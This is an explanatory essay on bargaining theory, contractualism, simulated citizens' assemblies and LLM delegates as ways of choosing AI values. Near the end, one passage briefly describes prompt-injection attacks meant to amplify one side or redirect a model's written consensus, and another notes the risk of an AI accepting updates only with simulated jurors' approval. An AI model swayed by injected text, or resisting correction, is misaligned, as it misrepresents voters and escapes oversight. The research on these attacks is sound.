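In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. The theory selects the deal with the largest product of their gains. In that deal, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 units to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Jack kept the toy, they would gain 8 and 6, and the product would be 48.

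It isn't obvious why anyone should multiply the gains. Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- Measuring one person's benefit in different units doesn't change the deal.
- No other available deal would be better for both people.
- If the two are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of gains and changes the units so that each person gains exactly 1. No other deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could toss a weighted coin between that deal and the original, and some weighting would give a product above 1, which was supposed to be the largest possible. The proof then adds imaginary deals to make a larger problem in which the two people are in identical positions and their gains can add up to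 at most 2. They must gain equally and waste nothing, so they gain 1 each. By the last condition, the answer stays the same when the imaginary deals are removed.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's rule still follows if the second condition is replaced by a requirement that the deal benefit each person. This requirement is also what makes bargaining attractive to minorities.

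### Dividing the health budget

With more than two people, the rule multiplies everyone's gains. Suppose the region spends a share a of its budget on hospitals, b on clinics and c on prevention, and each resident's benefit rises in proportion to the spending. Each of the 45 hospital supporters then gets 10a + 2c, each of the 35 clinic supporters gets 10b + 2c, and each of the 20 prevention supporters gets 3b + 10c. If nobody gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution maximises

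(10a + 2c)⁴⁵ × (10b + 2c)³⁵ × (3b + 10c)²⁰.

The best shares are about 41% for hospitals, 39% for clinics and 20% for prevention. The hospital supporters get 4.5 units each, the clinic supporters 4.3 and the prevention supporters 3.1. The total is about 417 units, compared with 450 if all the money goes to hospitals, but everyone gets something. The product rule ensures this because a single gain of zero would make the whole product zero.

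The answer depends on who counts as a party. If the three groups negotiated as three parties instead of as 100 people, hospitals would get 25%, clinics 33% and prevention 42%, because the group of 20 would count as much as the group of 45. Governments negotiating the rules of a worldwide chatbot would face the same choice, since Iceland and India could count equally or be weighted by population.

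The hospital supporters also have a reason to accept 4.5 units only if they would otherwise get nothing. If they expect to win a plurality vote when the talks fail, they can expect 10 units, which is the most any deal could give them.

### Who can afford to walk away

Suppose that if the talks fail, an old law keeps 40% of the budget going to hospitals and freezes the rest. The 45 would then get 4 units each, and everyone else would get nothing. The Nash shares become about 65% for hospitals, 24% for clinics and 12% for prevention. In effect, the hospitals take the 40% the law guarantees them, and the parties divide the remaining 60% in the same proportions as before.

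The hospital supporters' benefit rises from 4.5 to 6.7 units, while the clinic supporters' falls from 4.3 to 2.6 and the prevention supporters' from 3.1 to 1.9, even though nobody's health has changed. If the law guaranteed the hospitals 80%, they would end up with 88%. Everyone would still do better than with no deal, and so would still have a reason to sign.

The main objection to bargaining as a source of legitimacy is that it rewards people for advantages they already have, whether or not they deserve them. A worker with no savings has a good reason to accept a very low wage, but that doesn't show the wage is fair. Nash asked what rational people should expect to get from a negotiation. He assumed they had equal bargaining skill, but not that they started from equal positions.

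One reply is to replace the real starting point with a fair one. The region could disregard the old law and treat zero as the disagreement point. Or it could assume that, without a deal, each resident would control 1% of the money. If each spent her share on her favourite option, hospitals would get 45%, clinics 35% and prevention 20%. That would leave nothing to negotiate, because in this example moving money between any of the three always hurts somebody. Both starting points seem reasonable, but someone has to choose one before the bargaining begins, and choosing the second settles the whole budget.

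Another reply is to have people bargain without knowing which position they will occupy. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether she is a hospital supporter can't use the old law to her advantage. But philosophers and economists disagree about what she would choose.

### Harsanyi and the strength of preferences

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that she should assume an equal chance of being anyone in the society and pick whatever gives her the highest expected benefit. In the health example, the average benefit is 4.5 units for hospitals, 4.1 for clinics and 3.6 for prevention. Mixing the options only averages these numbers, so she would spend everything on hospitals and accept a 55% chance of getting nothing. Rawls expected people behind the same veil to protect themselves against the worst position. They would spend about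 35% on hospitals, 35% on clinics and 30% on prevention, which gives everyone about 4.1 units.

Harsanyi added a second argument in 1955. He proved that if each person and society as a whole rank gambles by expected benefit, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' benefits. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Nash's rule breaks these conditions. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 units and Bob none, and another does the reverse. The product of their benefits is zero in both cases. A coin toss between the two options gives each person an expected 5 units, for a product of 25, so Nash's rule ranks the toss above either result. Harsanyi's supporters consider this inconsistent, but people who value a fair chance in itself will see it as an advantage.

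A sum also needs the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave out. An interviewer could find out more by offering a hospital supporter a choice between prevention for certain and a gamble between hospitals and clinics, her least favorite option. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 20% chance of hospitals, prevention scores 2 on a scale where clinics score 0 and hospitals score 10. But she would give the same answer if she hardly cared about any of the options and her real scale ran from 0 to 1.

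Harsanyi's sum depends on such differences. If the 45 hospital supporters' units are worth half as much as everyone else's, the total for hospitals falls from 450 to 225, and clinics win with 410. The Nash shares stay the same, because halving those 45 gains reduces the product for every budget by the same factor. Bargaining therefore avoids comparing one person's benefit with another's. The disadvantage is that it gives someone who desperately needs treatment no more weight than someone with a mild preference.

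Avoiding comparisons doesn't lead to a unique rule, either. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of conditions for two people also leads to exactly one solution. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Extended to the 100 residents, it gives the same budget as Rawls's caution, because everyone's best possible result happens to be 10.

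Both rules also depend on people reporting their preferences honestly. If the 20 prevention supporters pretend that clinics are worth nothing to them, the Nash share for prevention rises from 20% to 33%, and their real benefit rises from 3.1 units to 4.2. Nash assumed that each person fully knows the other's preferences. An AI system that bargained on behalf of millions of people would have to rely on what those people told it or on what it could infer.

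### Deep democracy

*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes aligning AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning it responds to everything each person cares about and how much. It gives bargaining theory and quadratic voting as possible models. In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so people use more credits on the issues that matter most to them.

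John addresses people who want the long-term future to go well by their own standards. They may be unable to align AGI to their own values because others will build it, or they may think it would be wrong to try. They may also fear that if everyone tries, developers will race each other and destroy much of what they are competing for. John proposes deep democracy as their next-best option. It avoids both a dictator and a tyrannical majority, and it gives even very unusual values some place in the future. If a few possible uses of the future are enormously more valuable than the rest, it also raises the chance that at least some of them happen.

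Bargaining over all issues at once can help people with very different values. Suppose half the population assigns 9 units of value to getting its way on the oceans and 1 to getting its way on the Moon, and the other half assigns the reverse. Everyone gets 5 units if the two halves split each issue evenly, but 9 if each half decides the issue it cares about more.

The proposal doesn't say exactly how to combine people's values, though. John describes his ideal as close to enlightened preference utilitarianism, which adds up how well an outcome satisfies people's informed preferences. In the health example, maximizing this total gives all the money to hospitals and leaves 55 people with nothing, which breaks the promise that everyone's values will have a place. Nash's rule would give everyone's values a place, but someone must first choose a disagreement point for the whole world.

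Critics also ask who would adopt such a process. A person who controlled a powerful AI would usually get more of what she wants by having it pursue her own values. A company might never make the choice, because it sells models that millions of customers use for their own purposes. John's worry about racing is a partial answer. If five developers each have a 20% chance of shaping the future alone, and each values that at 100 units, each expects 20 units from racing, before counting any damage, so all five would prefer a compromise worth 40 units to each. But a developer with a 60% chance would expect 60 units from racing and refuse, so such an agreement is most likely before anyone has a clear lead.

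A more worrying problem is how much power the system would need to enforce the bargain. If one AI enforced a settlement across the world, an error in its record of people's values could harm everyone, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct it. One alternative is to leave power spread among many people and their AI systems and let them trade, as people already do, what they care about less for what they care about more. But trade gives the rich far more influence than the poor, so giving everyone a real say would require a great deal of redistribution. Trade also works badly for choices that everyone has to share, such as whether to build a dangerous system.

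### Claims instead of bargaining power

Some philosophers want to keep the idea of agreement but remove the influence of bargaining power. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should be aligned with the principles that a fair process would produce. They reject two familiar targets, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, because both are incomplete when a system deals with several parties. For example, a landlord may want help writing to a tenant, and what is most helpful to him may harm her. Neither target gives the tenant a reason to accept how the system treats her. Gabriel and Keeling think AI needs a justification that it can offer to the people it affects, even though they hold different values.

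The subtitle of their paper describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and a claim is different from bargaining power. The old law lets the hospital supporters hold out for a bigger share, but it doesn't strengthen their claim to treatment. A patient who will die without dialysis has a strong claim even if she can't pressure anyone.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel first argued for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, and he left room for different ways to handle claims of unequal strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it recommends adding some randomness to automated decisions. Suppose two patients need the only available machine and their claims compare as 60 to 40. A lottery with those odds gives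 each claim its due weight, whereas always choosing the stronger claim gives the other patient no chance. If 1,000 hospitals use the same software and it always chooses the stronger claim, patients with weaker claims will lose at every hospital. But someone still has to set the lottery's odds by comparing the patients' claims, and Nash's rule avoids such comparisons between people.

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2024) explain moral judgement as a way of approximating, with limited time and effort, what people would agree to. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that this psychological theory confuses contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to, with contractualism, which bases it on what people could justify to one another. They say that self-interest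 can't explain how people judge dealings between unequal parties, and that the theory also needs standards of fairness.

The dispute matters for AI because Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems that have to act among people with conflicting goals. A system can't negotiate before every decision, so it would use shortcuts to estimate what those people would agree to. If it estimated a bargain between people with unequal power, it would reproduce that inequality. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation.

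When an AI system estimates what people would agree to, nobody has actually agreed to it. Schuster and Kilov argue that people have good reason to accept public health officials' decisions without having negotiated them, because elected institutions oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that people can challenge. On this view, a tenant who objects to how an AI system treated her needs someone who must answer her, whatever agreement the system estimated.

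### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose behind a veil of ignorance, in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four and earned a bonus that rose with their own harvest. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed these members were people. Some fields had many trees and others very few.

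Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which helped the players with the best fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. The researchers told some participants which field they had before they chose. The others chose behind the veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

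In the first study, with 239 people, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, each with about 890 people, found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. Participants in the second of these played a real-time video game instead of reading a description. With a ratio of 2.6, if 50% of informed people chose to help the disadvantaged, about 72% would do so behind the veil.

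The researchers then gave people a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the study with the ratio of 2.6, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and now had a selfish reason to change their minds, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the others. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and then got a poor field, only 29% and 33% kept their principle. The results support Rawls's idea that choices made behind the veil can survive once people know their position. However, this round was hypothetical, so keeping the principle cost nobody any money.

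The results also bear on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Most people behind the veil helped the worst-off, as Rawls predicted, but caution doesn't seem to have been the main reason. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in choices, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for about 51%. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for another reason. Harsanyi could also reply that he was describing what a rational person should choose, which an experiment can't refute.

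The wording of the principles also mattered. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts, they found no clear effect of the veil on people's choices. Whoever writes the descriptions could therefore influence what the public chooses. The participants also had only two principles, so they couldn't choose a compromise such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone followed by the largest possible harvest.

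The most important limit for AI is that this veil hid people's positions but not their values. Everyone in the game wanted trees. People who disagree about whether an assistant should buy meat would still disagree if they didn't know how rich they were. Rawls's own veil also hides people's beliefs about how to live, but an experimenter can't make participants forget their religion. The studies are therefore better evidence about how to share benefits, as in a health budget, than about how to settle moral disputes.

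### Threats and hold-outs

Anyone who can change the disagreement point can change the agreement. Suppose the hospital supporters threaten a strike that would leave everyone else 2 units worse off than they would be with no budget. If the others believe them, the Nash share for hospitals rises from 41% to 56% without a strike. Nash (1950) later modeled the negotiation itself in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, and in the theory that grew out of this work, each side begins by choosing a threat.

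An AI system that used such a rule would give people a reason to become more dangerous before it consulted them. It could ignore any harm that people threaten only to get a better deal, but it would then have to distinguish such threats from legitimate refusals. Nurses who strike over unsafe wards, for example, also make others worse off until they get what they want. Labour law sets out which strikes are legitimate, and a bargain over the values of AI would need similar rules.

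A holdout can block an agreement without threatening anyone. If one of the 100 residents objects to all public medicine, any budget for it makes her worse off than having none, so no deal can benefit everybody. The others could compensate her, perhaps with a tax refund, but then people with no real objection would have a reason to invent one. The others could also go ahead without her, which may well be right, but then not everyone would have a reason to accept the settlement, and they would need a different justification for imposing it on her. Some of the world's eight billion people would certainly prefer no deal, so a worldwide agreement can't depend on unanimous consent alone.

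### People who are not at the table

People who can't take part in bargaining get no concessions, because nobody needs their agreement. Suppose the region also has the 30 small children from the voting example, who would benefit from each option as much as the prevention supporters do. If someone bargains on their behalf, the Nash share for prevention rises from 20% to 53%, while hospitals fall to 24% and clinics to 23%. If nobody does, the children lose nearly half the benefit they would otherwise get, about 3 units out of 6, even if every adult bargains fairly.

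Parents can speak for children reasonably well, but speaking for people who haven't been born is much harder, because today's decisions affect how many of them there will be and what they will want. If each future person counted as a party, they could outnumber everyone alive, and whoever spoke for them would control the result. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that theories based on agreement can't easily explain the moral judgements people make about future generations and animals. For example, most people think torturing a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, even though the dog was never a party to any agreement.

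John's deep democracy has the same gap. It responds to the values of every person, so animals and future people would count only as much as living people cared about them. Trustees with their own votes would protect them better, but before the bargaining started, living people would have to decide how many votes the trustees got.

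## Simulating what the public would decide

Mini-publics and negotiations are too slow to settle every disputed question that a widely used AI system faces, such as whether a chatbot should tell a joke about a religion or help a man write a comforting lie to his dying mother. Some researchers therefore want a model to predict what people would decide.

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike suggested recording real deliberations and training a model to imitate them. He worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own, not the company's. He distinguished adapting an assistant to its user from setting general rules for what anyone may use it for and how it behaves by default. He feared that commercial incentives would determine these rules if nobody set up a better process.

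A mini-public could write a model's constitution, but it couldn't judge every example that developers use in training. Leike put the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, a million questions would cost $200 billion. By his estimate, a 2023 language model could simulate tens of hours of discussion for a dollar and produce a provisional answer in minutes instead of weeks.

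### Leike's four steps

The developers first collect conversations that raise questions of value, such as politically sensitive requests and cases that existing policies don't clearly cover. They leave out questions of fact and mathematics.

They then hire people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions. AI assistants look up facts, write a neutral overview and help the participants understand one another, while the participants make value judgements. The developers record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about her upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences, because people of the same age, sex and income often disagree.

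In the third step, the developers train a language model on the recordings to predict what a person with a given background would say. In the fourth, they give the model a new question. If the real participants discussed lying to a dying parent, the new question might be whether to help someone lie to a child about a dead pet. Several copies of the model, each with a different background, discuss the question, and the developers combine the copies' conclusions.

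Leike leaves open how to combine the simulated citizens' views. They could talk until they reach a compromise, or hold a ranked or quadratic vote. Real people might secretly trade votes under quadratic voting, but developers could prevent simulated citizens from doing so. The choice of rule can decide the winner, as the health budget showed, so Leike suggests repeating the simulation with other rules and participants to see whether the answer changes.

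People would check the results. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that lets a user object to it. Pressing it has a simulated mini-public discuss whether the answer was appropriate, and the user can read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagrees with ChatGPT, the case can go to human reviewers and then into the training data.

He also wants regular comparisons with real deliberations. How well a model predicts the exact words in a transcript is a poor measure, since people can express the same view in many ways. The participants could rate how well the model represents them, but the most relevant test, and the most expensive, is whether a simulated mini-public reaches the same decision as a real one.

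This test conflicts with one of the proposal's attractions. Leike points out that a simulation can include people who would be very hard to recruit, and even combinations of characteristics that no living person has. But he also says that checking a simulation effectively requires backgrounds that belong to real people who can deliberate. The simulation would therefore be hardest to check for the small groups that real panels tend to miss.

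### What people would want if they knew more

Leike's subtitle calls the proposal a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as the goal for a friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (LessWrong, *coherent extrapolated volition*) and had grown up further together. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

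A later version, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets more demanding conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The AI would act on the result only to the extent that most existing people would then want the same things.

The two proposals can give opposite answers. Suppose 70% of people want assistants to buy meat, but 90% would oppose it if they knew everything about animals' minds. A faithful simulation of today's public would let assistants buy meat, while coherent extrapolated volition would count against it. If people's extrapolated wishes were evenly divided instead, there would be no shared wish to act on.

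Leike wants to represent the values people have now. When those values change, developers would record new deliberations and retrain the model. He accepts that this limits moral progress to the speed at which people change their minds. He would like simulated citizens to be better informed and more intelligent, but education tends to change people's values, and he doesn't know how to make these improvements without changing the citizens' values too.

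Researchers can compare a simulated mini-public with a real one, but they have no such comparison for an extrapolation of what people would want if they knew everything an advanced AI would know, because nobody has ever known that much. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that a developer could tell a language model to think hard about humanity's extrapolated volition and act on it. An outsider couldn't tell whether the model's answer reflected humanity's wishes or the model's own moral judgement. Arbital recommends extrapolated volition as a goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

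### A delegate for every citizen

A simulated mini-public represents types of people. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed instead giving each citizen her own software agent. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) explains that elections make people choose between bundles of policies. A voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy can't have both. Voting on every proposal separately would solve this, but few people have the time. So a personal agent could learn a citizen's preferences and vote for her.

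She could also correct or replace the agent, which she can't do with a simulated stranger who shares her background. She would have less control if most agents ran on the same company's model. Gudiño and colleagues think competition between suppliers reduces the risk of manipulation, but if four-fifths of a country used one supplier, a single update could change millions of votes at once.

Agents could negotiate as well as vote. In the health budget, a clinic supporter's agent might accept a larger hospital in exchange for a clinic in her town. To do this well, the agent would need information about how much she cared about each and the worst offer she would accept. A model that only predicts which of two proposals she would pick doesn't provide this. If the other side's agent obtained her worst acceptable offer, it could offer her only that.

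Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), extends the idea to political parties. He builds agents for Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records and has agents from the same party deliberate, to see whether their joint statements cover more of the party's range of opinion than its official communications do. An advantage of such agents is that the politicians they simulate can read the statements and object publicly.

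### How well models predict political choices

Gudiño and colleagues tested the idea for individual citizens with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Online, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of a random half of the volunteers, along with details such as their age, education, location and politics. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

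The best model, LLaMA-2, was right about 77% of the time and three of the others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. At 77%, a delegate casting 100 votes would get about 23 wrong, and the citizen wouldn't know which ones without checking.

The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. All three exceptions involved left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Bolsonaro's programme, which is the kind of choice a delegate has to predict to do better than a party label. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could not be used to make a prediction, and the models were right 65 to 77% of the time.

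Predictions about the whole group were more useful. The researchers ranked each policy by the share of its comparisons that it won, then tried to estimate these shares from a small sample. They measured accuracy with R², which is 100% when the estimates match the real shares exactly. A sample of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the volunteers in the sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Models that also learned from a person's earlier choices, as a real delegate would, improved the estimates even more.

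These figures describe 267 people who chose to visit a website, not the Brazilian electorate. The 2026 thesis reprints the results without repeating the experiment on new participants. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may predict better. Some of the tested models often changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the two policies. Gudiño and colleagues say language models aren't ready for a full system of this kind.

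### Errors that fall on some groups

All six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices better than everyone else's. The researchers compared equal numbers from each group, so this wasn't simply because the volunteers included more liberals. An earlier study they cite, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, found instead that models best reproduced the opinions of young, low-income moderates who hadn't finished high school. A government would therefore need to test each new system, because each may predict different people's choices poorly.

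Predicting one group's choices less accurately than another's can reverse the result, even if the average accuracy stays the same. Suppose 520 people want clinics and 480 want hospitals. If a system predicts both groups' choices with 77% accuracy, it predicts about 511 votes for clinics and 489 for hospitals, so clinics still win, but by less. If it instead predicts correctly for 70% of the clinic supporters and 85% of the hospital supporters, its overall accuracy is still about 77%, but it predicts 436 votes for clinics and 564 for hospitals.

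High overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure to represent a minority. If 90% of people support a policy, a system that predicts support from everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about every opponent. A fair test would report accuracy for each group and for people who disagree with most of their own group. The Brazilian study reports accuracy by group but gives only a few hints about accuracy for these dissenters. Leike also expects simulations to do worse on very unusual views.

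### A simulated assembly that changed a model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues went further in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and used simulated citizens to change a model's preferences. They had found that large language models choose fairly consistently when asked to compare outcomes, and that some of these choices are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that one atheist's life was worth the lives of roughly ten Christians.

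To replace such preferences, they prepared 12,746 questions, each asking which of two outcomes is better. They drew six citizen profiles for each question from American census data, which included details such as age, occupation and income, and had a large model answer as each of the six. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce the votes. If four of the six chose option A, the training pushed the smaller model towards choosing A 67% of the time.

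The researchers kept 2,550 questions out of the training as a test. The smaller model's answers matched the simulated majority's on 73.2% of them before the training and 90.6% afterwards. They also report that the model's political bias fell. This is good evidence that developers can give a model a chosen set of preferences and that it will apply them to new questions.

No real person voted, so the result isn't evidence that the American public held these preferences. The simulated citizens didn't discuss anything either, so the procedure was closer to a very small opinion poll than to an assembly. If 60% of the population prefers option A, a random sample of six has a majority for A only 54% of the time. It ties 28% of the time and has a majority for B the other 18%. Training on thousands of questions would average out some of this noise, but it wouldn't correct any mistake the large model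 made about a whole group.

The researchers' instructions also affected who these citizens were. The census doesn't record party, so they made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, whatever the rest of the profile said, and included no independents. They told the large model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones. This made one party more moderate than the other before anyone voted. The researchers may have had a good reason, such as correcting a bias in the model, but members of a real assembly would probably call it rigging.

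### Predicted consent and actual consent

Better models could fix many of these problems, but even a perfect prediction of the public's choice would not mean the public had authorised it. Suppose a forecaster has called every election correctly for a century. Her forecast is excellent evidence of how people will vote, but the candidate she names has no right to take office until people authorise the winner by voting.

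The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about Rawls's imagined agreement behind the veil of ignorance. He argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker kind. If people would have had good reasons to agree to a rule, their hypothetical agreement can still show that the rule is fair, but then those reasons support the rule and the imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

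Actual consent also gives people powers that a prediction doesn't. A resident who is asked about the health budget can refuse, set conditions or change her mind. If the government only predicts that she would agree, she never gave consent and so can't withdraw it. Slater's assistant makes the same mistake by ordering the right furniture without asking.

Even so, predicted consent sometimes matters a great deal. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient partly because the patient would probably agree, but if the patient is awake, she has to ask, however confident she is of the answer. A chatbot that must reply in two seconds is much like the surgeon with the unconscious patient, since nobody can consult the public in time. A developer writing a rule that will apply for the next year has plenty of time to ask people, so being able to predict their answer is a poor reason not to ask.

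Coherent extrapolated volition is further from actual consent than Leike's proposal is, because it appeals to what a person would want after changes that might make her hard to recognise. For example, a woman who eats meat may learn that a better-informed version of herself would have stopped. This could be a good reason for her to reconsider, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to stop her now.

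A personal delegate is different because the citizen can authorise it, as she might give a lawyer power of attorney. Its votes can then count as hers even when it makes a mistake. But if it casts 500 votes a year and she looks at none of them, she has authorised it only in name and controls very little. It could ask her about the 50 votes it was least sure of, and tell her about any decision that would be hard to reverse. She would still have to trust its estimate of its own uncertainty.

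### Review and veto

Leike largely concedes the point about legitimacy. He says a major weakness is that most people would take no part in a simulated mini-public and wouldn't understand the technology behind it. He also admits that nobody would be clearly to blame for a bad decision. He defends the proposal as a cheap approximation to human decisions, and wants real people and democratic institutions to keep making the important ones.

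He compares it with what companies do now, which is to have staff write a policy that the model interprets. No real assembly would decide whether a chatbot should help with the lie about the dead pet. A simulated discussion is more open than the current practice because anyone can read and challenge it, although the transcript, like other reasons a model writes, may not show how the model reached its answer.

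Simulating what the public would decide is defensible if a public body sets the limits first and can overrule the results. The simulation would then have delegated authority, as civil servants do when they guess what a legislature would want in a case the law doesn't mention. A company that sets up a simulated assembly on its own can't claim that authority, however accurate the assembly is.

The human checks would also have to find the mistakes. Suppose real mini-publics review 100 randomly chosen decisions a year, at a cost of $20 million, and disagree with five. The true error rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent, or 20,000 to 110,000 mistakes per million decisions. A problem that affects one decision in 100 would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. Reviewers would do better to choose more cases that affect small groups or that closely divided the simulated citizens.

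An objection button mainly helps the people who see the answer. The man who asked for help with the letter can object if the chatbot refuses, but if it agrees, his mother will never know that she could have objected.

Someone may also attack the system through prompt injection, which means putting wording into a text to change how a language model behaves. Gudiño-Rosero uses opinions from a 2023 British deliberative experiment to test whether such attacks can amplify one side or redirect the consensus that a model writes. He reports that models that reason before answering resist the attacks better. Even a small weakness could matter if millions of delegates read the same proposal, because one hidden sentence might shift all their votes in the same direction.

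The people who run a simulation could bias it more easily than any outsider. Astral Codex Ten asks whether a company would accept a jury of ordinary people who didn't want its AI to respect transgender people's pronouns, or would pick a different jury. It also warns that the views of a dozen people from 2025 could govern the distant future, since the AI might allow an update only if the simulated jurors agreed to one. Leike's plan to record new deliberations would prevent this only if real people could require new ones without the simulation's approval.

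## What people accept

A simulated assembly could match the public's opinions perfectly and still fail if people refused to accept its decisions. Claimants can appeal every denial, residents can block a building site, and voters can elect a party that promises to switch the system off. Acceptance affects how long an arrangement lasts and how much force a government needs to maintain it, but it doesn't show that anyone was entitled to decide.

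### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The best-known figure on the subject comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, which reported that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. The Spanish university announced the result under the headline *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. Support was 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain.

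The headline simplified the question, which asked how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI algorithm that would have access to their data "to maximise your interests". People who just wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. So did people who would like such an algorithm but doubted that anyone could build one, because the question assumed that it would work. Respondents could choose between two answers in favour and two against, with no "don't know" option. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour.

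The sample was also fairly small, at 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). If each country had about 250 respondents, the margin of error for one country is around six points, so the true figure for Britain could be from 25% to 37%.

People responded very differently to another question in the same survey, which told them that AI often makes more accurate decisions than humans, then asked which they would rather have decide various matters. Only about 30% of Europeans chose AI for their own welfare payments, and 25% for a mortgage. Support for an algorithm in parliament may therefore have mostly reflected dissatisfaction with parliament. Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, connected that support with a long decline in people's belief in democracy.

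Other wordings also produce lower figures. In 2019, IE University found that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The question had changed by 2021, so the higher figure that year doesn't necessarily mean that support had doubled. In Germany, 46% favoured the algorithm in parliament in 2021, but *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a representative German survey from 2023 in which about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions.

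### Better decisions, but not for us

The newest comparable figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when participants were asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decided for them, 8.4% chose a human who decided for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves.

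Part of this gap comes from the form of the questions, since it is easier to agree with a statement than to pick one option over several others. But even when asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many people therefore seem to agree with Estlund that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to give orders.

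Participants could also vote on one another's reasons. One of the most popular was that humans should decide because they have to live with the results, while the AI "is not affected at all". But this argument would also rule out human judges, who aren't affected by the sentences they hand down. It may work better for laws, which bind the people who make them.

A much higher figure, 58%, is also in circulation, but the project's own publications are inconsistent about what it measures. It is probably the share of people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, as CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the project's year, instead gives 58% as the share who thought AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. The CleanTechnica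 article, the ninth round and the project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, all give 37% for better decisions.

People can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern, just as they can trust a doctor without wanting him to be prime minister. Agnew reports that more people distrust AI companies (36.9%) than chatbots (15.5%). A government that bought an AI system to make decisions would also involve the company behind it, so the public's trust in chatbots might not extend to that system.

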